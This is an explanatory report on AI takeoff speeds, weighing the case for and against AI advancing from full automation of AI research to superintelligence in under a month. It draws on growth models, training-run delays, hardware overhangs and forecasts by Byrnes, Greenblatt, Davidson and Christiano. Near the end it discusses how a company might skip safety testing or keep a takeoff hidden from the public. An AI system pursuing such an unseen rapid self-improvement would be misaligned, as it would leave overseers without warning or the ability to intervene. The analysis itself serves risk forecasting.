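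Christiano expected AI to become useful gradually, over something like a year rather than weeks. But he accepted that takeoff would probably be abrupt if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day began to. A law that kept AI out of AI research for years would create this danger if a government suddenly repealed it.

### Computers waiting for an idea

A hardware overhang exists when there are plenty of computers before anyone finds the software that can make full use of them. Suppose a company is running the 15,000 AI researchers in Greenblatt's forecast. If someone then found an algorithm that did the same work with a thousandth of the computing power, the company could run 15 million on the same machines just by copying the new software onto them. At the ordinary pace of software progress, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes almost four years.

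The size of the overhang depends on how much hardware the AI uses at first. Bostrom calculated that if a program fits on a personal computer, a project could run thousands of times as many copies by spending about a million dollars. A program that fills a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale up. Leading AI companies already use enormous data centres, so they can't suddenly buy a thousand times more computing power. A large overhang would therefore require AI to suddenly become far cheaper to run, or people to leave chips unused for a long time.

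An AI can also be copied many times without becoming smarter. Bostrom was confident that extra hardware could provide more and faster copies, but less sure that it would make each copy more intelligent. Fifteen million expert researchers would still have to do the research that leads to superintelligence.

### A new kind of AI

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, made a detailed case for a sudden takeoff. He doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent, but he expects someone to discover a different learning algorithm, similar to the human brain's, probably within 5 to 25 years.

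Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. Its outer layer, the cortex, consists largely of one structure repeated about 100 million times, and he thinks the cortex starts with very little built-in knowledge and learns the rest. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers haven't found.

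Byrnes expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until it is nearly finished. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so its early versions would do little that language models couldn't do better, and few people would notice them. Byrnes guesses that once it could do anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research, compared with the millions he takes *AI 2027* to imply.

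The new AI would also need very little hardware. Byrnes thinks that one gaming graphics chip could be enough to train and run an AI with human-level ability, in which case the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such AIs. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be fast even without more effort, and self-improvement would only shorten its final part.

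Byrnes puts the time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligent at between zero and two years. At the short end, a single training run could go from one to the other within a week. His range therefore includes a sub-month takeoff, though he doesn't present it as his central forecast. Thirty person-years of research would take a team of thirty people a year. That team could finish within a month only if the work took 2.5 person-years or less. Existing AI could reduce the human labour needed. If it multiplied each researcher's labour by ten, as Cotra estimates it did at Anthropic in 2026, thirty person-years would shrink to three.

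Byrnes expected language models to remain ordinary tools, like programming software. The acceleration at Anthropic counts against that prediction. It also makes it more likely that language models will automate AI research before anyone finds a better algorithm, though one could still exist.

The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest part of the argument, because a simple idea can still take a long time to perfect. Greenblatt replied to Byrnes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, even though developing such models took many years of research.

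Byrnes also compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, seems to fit this pattern. In one training run, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to slightly above the best in about 25 hours. But Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. He estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

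### Greenblatt's 3%

Greenblatt put the chance of the most extreme version of this scenario at about 3%. For it to happen:

- a small team would have to build the AI with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide;
- the AI would have to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in less than two weeks;
- the team would have to do this before any larger, better-funded group had created powerful AI.

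The estimate also assumes that other groups are not deliberately holding AI back for a long time, for example because of regulation. Greenblatt said the figure was not very stable, and that he would give a slightly higher one in a formal forecast out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely.

He regarded the huge investment in AI as evidence against the sudden scenario, because only the rival view had predicted it. But he considered the evidence modest, favoring the rival view by about two to one. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give the sudden scenario a one-in-three chance.

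The 3% does not cover every takeoff of less than a month, since a large company with a large data centre could also make a sudden breakthrough. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance of AI jumping ahead by at least two years' worth of progress before it could fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance of such a jump before extreme superintelligence. Such a jump might make takeoff start sooner without completing it.

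He also considered a case in which each gain in effective compute suddenly starts to raise AI's ability by more. A tenfold gain currently raises it by about one standard deviation of human variation, but this could rise to between four and six. At five, two tenfold gains would cover the roughly ten standard deviations between the best human researchers and superintelligence. If software improved 15 times faster than usual, as Greenblatt expects after full automation, this would take about ten weeks. That fits his own view that such a takeoff would last months, or maybe weeks, rather than days.

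### What would have to be true

AI could advance suddenly without improving itself, or go through an intelligence explosion after years of slower growth. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, therefore considers sudden jumps separately from feedback loops of self-improvement. It compares a missing idea to missing gears in a machine. For example, a 99% complete computer simulation of a brain would probably have far less than 99% of the brain's abilities.

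| Route to a sub-month takeoff | What it requires | Who took it seriously in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A sudden new idea | A far better learning method exists, and its early versions are almost useless | Byrnes expects this; Greenblatt gives a large jump a 10% to 20% chance |
| A hardware overhang | AI suddenly needs far less computing power than its developers have, and extra copies or speed quickly make it more capable | Byrnes, as part of the same scenario; Kokotajlo thinks accumulated chips could make a late takeoff extremely fast |
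| A very strong feedback loop | Improvements don't get much harder to find, software has no limit just above human level, and research rarely has to wait for experiments | Davidson and Houlden, and Kokotajlo and Lifland, but only as an unlikely extreme |

Davidson and Houlden's growth model shows roughly how strong the feedback loop would have to be for a takeoff to last only weeks. Suppose AI initially makes software progress 32 times faster and returns to research start at 3.6, the highest values in their ranges, with the other inputs at their medians. Nine years of ordinary progress, roughly the distance to superintelligence, then takes about three weeks. With returns still starting at 3.6 but an initial speed-up of 8, their median, it takes twelve weeks. If returns start at their median of 1.2, progress almost stops before it gets that far, even with the 32-fold speed-up.

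The loop could also finish within a month if AI labour could very easily replace scarce chips, or if a superhuman AI researcher sped up research 417-fold, the estimate Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected. None of these calculations includes a separate delay for training each new model.

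## What are the arguments against a takeoff shorter than a month?

A takeoff of under a month would need AI to improve far faster than it ever has, and it would end before a company could finish a training run of the usual length. Some experiments take days or weeks however well anyone plans them. By the time a takeoff starts, weaker AI will probably have made many of the easy improvements. Takeoff here starts when AI can do all of AI research and ends with superintelligence, and a later starting point would change the answer.

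### The speed it would take

To make three years of ordinary progress in a month, AI has to improve 36 times as fast as usual. Making nine years of progress in a month, roughly the amount needed to reach superintelligence in Davidson and Houlden's growth model, takes 108 times the usual pace, and making ten years takes 120 times.

Software has to speed up even more, because a company can't add many chips in a month. They assume that software normally supplies half of all progress, so software alone would have to improve 72 times as fast as usual to deliver three years of progress in a month, and 216 times as fast to deliver nine. For comparison, METR's estimate for Anthropic in 2026 was about twice the old pace of overall progress, and Greenblatt's median for software after full automation is about 15 times.

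*AI 2027* also forecasts a takeoff much longer than a month. Forethought estimates that this forecast fits about six years of progress into the eight months from the superhuman coder to the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and perhaps four more years into the next five months. Progress in both periods is nine to ten times faster than the ordinary pace. Fitting the same ten years into one month would require progress 13 times faster than in the forecast.

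These multiples are averages, though, and an accelerating process can be slow in its first week and extremely fast in its last. Davidson and Houlden doubt that 30 years of progress could fit into one year because they think software would reach its efficiency limits first. But one month at 36 times the usual pace requires only three orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, well within the limits they consider plausible.

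The required speed is possible in principle, but a shortage of chips could rule it out. Under the formula Davidson uses for the compute bottleneck, software progress can reach 72 times its old pace only if the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is above about 0.86. His range for that elasticity starts at 0.83, which is too low.

### A training run longer than the takeoff

Chan and colleagues say a large training run can take three months or more. Runs had been getting around 30% longer each year for a decade, and big ones, such as the run behind Meta's Llama 3, took up to 90 days. Releases can be closer together than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But a company can produce a new release by training an existing model further, so a short gap doesn't show how quickly it could train a replacement from scratch.

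Davidson examined the problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. His median estimate, ignoring training, is that software has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. Training runs that stay the same length take up more of each cycle as research speeds up, so the company also has to halve their length each time research speed doubles. It can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. Research speed then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

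Retraining adds one to the number of software doublings needed to double the speed of research, so it slows a takeoff most when that number is small. In a very aggressive scenario, research speed doubles every time software doubles. Retraining means software has to double twice instead of once, so the acceleration takes twice as long. Retraining is therefore a stronger argument against a takeoff of weeks than against one of a year or two.

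That analysis assumes that a company has been shortening its training runs all along. Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models in which full automation arrives while runs are still long. Software efficiency is by then doubling about once a month, roughly ten times the ordinary pace. The company then uses half its computing power to find better algorithms and half to train its AI further. Little changes at first, because the new training is small next to the 100 days of training the AI has already had. After 60 days, the AI's total effective training is only 1.6 times what it was at the start.

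| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

These are the times until the equations reach infinity. Reaching superintelligence would take slightly less time, since most of the gains come just before the end. Davidson concludes that, unless the parameters are very extreme, an explosion would last more than 10 months if the first run took 100 days and more than 7 months if it took 30. His most extreme case takes more than 3 months with retraining and more than 1 month without it.

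In the spreadsheets, a 100-day training run makes both fast and slow takeoffs about three times as long. So the idea that retraining slows the fastest scenarios most comes mainly from his first analysis, though the 30-day figures also weakly support it.

Davidson names several ways to avoid the delay. Companies might already have cut their training runs to a month or less by the time AI automates research. Two other kinds of progress would provide more AI labour immediately, without a new training run: software that lets AI run on less compute, and improvements made after the initial training, such as better prompts, better tools and fine-tuning. His spreadsheets leave out the last two.

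Shorter runs are what a company in a hurry would choose anyway. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible training run from the pace of progress in hardware and software, because a company that waits can start with something better. Suppose only software improves, and training efficiency doubles every d days. A run of T days that ends on a fixed date then produces a model in proportion to:

T × 2^(−T/d)

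The best length for a training run is about 1.44 times the time it takes training efficiency to double. Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency normally doubles every six months, which makes the best run almost nine months long. If software improves eight times as fast, the best length falls to 33 days, and at 32 times as fast, to eight days.

But an eight-day training run uses about a twelfth of the computing power of a 100-day run on the same chips, so the software has to become twelve times more efficient before the new model is as good as the old one. At 32 times the ordinary pace, that takes about three weeks. With the eight days of training, the company would need 29 days to produce a replacement that only equals the AI it started with. At eight times the ordinary pace, it would need about 70 days.

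A takeoff shorter than a month is close to impossible if progress depends on training new models from scratch and the AI that automates research came from a 100-day training run. The most promising way around this is to keep improving the existing model, but nobody knows how far that can go. Davidson and Houlden suspect that improvements made after the initial training might run into strong diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. Making the same AI cheaper to run provides more researchers, but it doesn't make them smarter.

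The objection is also weak against Byrnes's scenario, in which a single short training run could be enough, without training a chain of successors.

Davidson and Houlden later added retraining to their growth model, which changed their published odds by no more than two percentage points. They assumed that training runs get shorter in step with faster research, which also makes progress slow more gradually when improvements become hard to find. Their odds cover progress within a year and within four months, and retraining matters less over those periods than it would within a month. The AI Futures Project's own allowance for retraining, however, made very fast takeoffs less likely.

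### Delays that thinking can't remove

Training the final model is only part of the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) draws on evidence from the share listings of the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Before a final run, companies experiment at several scales, generate synthetic data, check which ideas work and train models that they never release. A company that no longer needed the final run would still have to do most of its R&D computing.

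Many experiments can run side by side, so using a large share of the computing doesn't necessarily mean taking a large share of the time. The delay comes from experiments that need the results of earlier ones. An AI that thinks 60 times as fast as a person, as in Greenblatt's forecast, can do five years of thinking in a month. But it still has to wait a week for the result of a week-long experiment, which is 14 months of its thinking time. Six such experiments in a row would take six weeks, even if planning and interpreting them took no time.

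AI could shorten the chain by planning for several possible results in advance and running all the follow-up experiments at once. It could also finish a week-long experiment in a day by using seven times as many chips, if the work divides neatly. Both methods use chips that other experiments need, so this argument partly depends on the compute bottleneck. We don't know how many large experiments have to happen in sequence. Two or three would fit into a month, but twenty almost certainly wouldn't.

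Halstead's figure, that a quarter of simulated takeoffs last at least six months, fairly reflects that uncertainty. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the blog Interconnects, is more confident. It accepts that coding assistants are making very hard problems in scaling up AI approachable, but argues that this kind of self-improvement doesn't lead to a fast takeoff.

Evaluation and release also take time. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of a model's training and its public announcement. Anthropic was using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and made it public on 7 April, six weeks later, which is longer than an entire sub-month takeoff would last.

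Release delays are therefore a poor argument against a very short takeoff. Anthropic's staff could use the model throughout those six weeks. A company that wanted better AI for its own research would not have to release it at all, so the public might not hear of the takeoff until it had finished.

Checks before a company uses a model internally would delay the research itself. If a company spent one week testing each of four successive AI models, the tests alone would take 28 days. Davidson and Houlden's model assumes no pauses for people to understand what is happening, make sure the AI is safe or assess the legal risks. A company could choose to skip these pauses, so they would protect the world only if companies kept to them under pressure or governments enforced them.

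Tadepalli's worry about data from other fields also applies to a takeoff this short. If surpassing the best doctors takes new results from patients, many of those results would take longer than a month to appear. An AI could then be overwhelmingly better at AI research after 30 days without being superintelligent.

### Weaker AI comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse version, because slightly worse versions of a technology are usually easier to make. In Christiano's view, that weaker AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the stronger one.

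Investors would have a financial reason to build a weaker AI first. Christiano argued that if a company can raise a certain sum to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could almost certainly have justified spending half as much on an AI that would only transform it, because they would have made enormous profits during those six months.

The same reasoning applies to AI research. An AI that can do most of the research will speed it up before another AI can do all of it. Forethought gives the example of an AI that makes software improve 30 times as fast when it takes over research completely. Earlier systems might already have made software improve ten times as fast. In just six months at that pace, they would make five years' worth of improvements, starting with the easiest, and leave harder problems for the fully automated workforce.

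Yudkowsky objected that a weaker version of a technology can exist without mattering. An hour before Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could very nearly do so, but it produced no useful power. A year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thought regulations and slow institutions would stop weaker AI from transforming the economy, even if it were capable of it.

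Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas companies try to make every AI as useful as they can. If some general reasoning ability is very valuable, they will look for a crude, expensive version of it long before they can build a good one.

The history of AI since then favours Christiano. In a later exchange with Byrnes, he suggested judging the two views by how much money AI earns before takeoff. Suppose someone who expects a sudden takeoff thinks AI's annual revenue just beforehand could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each factor of ten equally likely. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion. Revenue had therefore passed through more than half of that range without a takeoff,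 which lowers the odds of the sudden view, relative to a view that predicted the growth, by a factor of a little over two.

Byrnes replied that his view implies nothing about the revenue of language models, because he expects the dangerous AI to be of a different kind. This is a reasonable defence of a takeoff that begins with an unknown algorithm, but it doesn't support a sub-month takeoff that starts with the language models companies already use.

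Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance despite his argument, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. A smooth takeoff can also be short. His argument implies that by the time AI takes over the last of the research, the work will already be going faster than usual, which would shorten the rest of the takeoff, but many of the easy gains will be gone, which would lengthen it.

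### Testing the growth model at its limits

Davidson and Houlden's model can show how favorable the inputs must be for progress to fit into a month. This report uses their rule for how doubling times change, and their assumption that software had been doubling every three months, to calculate how long software takes to double 24 times, which is three years of ordinary progress. They did not publish this calculation themselves.

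The test holds r, the returns to research, at its starting value. In the published model, r falls as software approaches its limits, so takeoff would be slower than in the test. The other inputs are the initial speed-up and p, which measures how much extra labour speeds up research.

| Initial speed-up | r | p | Time for 24 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (median) | 1.2 (median) | 0.3 (median) | 189 days |
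| 32 (highest) | 1.2 (median) | 0.3 (median) | 47 days |
| 8 (median) | 3.6 (highest) | 0.6 (highest) | 44 days |
| 32 (highest) | 1.2 (median) | 0.6 (highest) | 35 days |
| 32 (highest) | 3.6 (highest) | 0.3 (median) | 20 days |
| 32 (highest) | 3.6 (highest) | 0.6 (highest) | 11 days |

A takeoff shorter than a month requires both a high initial speed-up and high returns. If r and p are at their highest, the initial speed-up must be about 12 or more for the 24 doublings to fit into 30 days. If r is at its highest and p is at its median, the initial speed-up must be at least 21. If r is at its median, the doublings take 35 days even with p and the initial speed-up at their highest.

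Davidson and Houlden treat the three inputs as independent. If the inputs are drawn at random from their ranges, about 4% of draws give three years of progress in the first month. About 3% give nine years, nearly as many, because a process fast enough to make three years of progress in a month completes its later doublings in almost no time. These percentages depend on ranges that Davidson and Houlden partly guessed, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Inputs outside those ranges would also allow a faster takeoff.

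Retraining makes the combination rarer. The rule in Davidson and Houlden's later version lengthens the 11 days to 15 and the 44 days to 60. That rule still assumes the company has already shortened its training runs to match the speed of its research. A company with 100-day runs would finish only about a tenth of one run during an 11-day takeoff.

### What would rule it out

The required speed, Christiano's argument and the stress test make a sub-month takeoff unlikely, but not impossible. It would be impossible only if some step that AI can't skip had to take a month or more. That step could be a training run from scratch, if the existing model had little room to improve, or a long sequence of large experiments. Scarce chips could also slow progress enough to rule it out. The evidence for each of these limits is only suggestive.

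To finish within a month, a takeoff would need both short training runs and plenty of easy improvements, but the most natural ways of getting one tend to remove the other. If automation arrives gradually, companies have time to shorten their training runs, so retraining causes little delay, but weaker AI uses up many of the easy improvements in the meantime. If automation arrives suddenly, the easy improvements are still there, but the company probably has training runs that last for months.

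A new algorithm that needs little computing power could provide both at once, so it is a more credible route to a takeoff of weeks than speeding up today's research, although nobody has discovered one. For the language models companies use now, going from full automation of AI research to superintelligence in under a month deserves a probability of a few per cent at most. The growth model gives about 3% before accounting for retraining, and most of the other delays it leaves out would lower that number.

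### Starting the clock later

A takeoff shorter than a month is much more plausible if we start counting from a more capable AI, because some of the progress has already been made and research is already fast. If only three of the nine years of progress remain, the pace needed to finish in a month falls from 108 times normal to 36.

*AI 2027* shows how much the length of a takeoff depends on where you start counting. It estimates that going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence takes about five and a half months, while going from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) takes just under two. By the same arithmetic, the last month begins roughly a quarter of the way from the SIAR to superintelligence, when research is going about 430 times as fast as people could do it without AI. Someone who started counting there could call the same scenario a one-month takeoff.

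The growth model gives a similar result when returns to research are very high. With an r of 3.6 and median values for the other inputs, the takeoff lasts twelve weeks. The first of the nine years of progress takes about eight weeks, and the other eight years take about four weeks.

Measuring from a different starting point can't make every takeoff shorter than a month. In the model's median case, the fastest doubling of software takes eight and a half days, so even the fastest month contains fewer than four doublings, or less than half a year of progress at the ordinary rate.

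Choosing an earlier end point can also shorten the interval. A SAR that is already close to expert level in other fields might become a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) within weeks, because it would have little left to learn. Getting from there to superintelligence could still take months.

A sub-month takeoff that starts at the SIAR would give anyone hoping to intervene much more warning than one that starts at full automation of AI research. In *AI 2027*'s calculation, research has been speeding up for more than seven months by the time the SIAR arrives, so a company that measured its own pace of progress would have had that long to notice.
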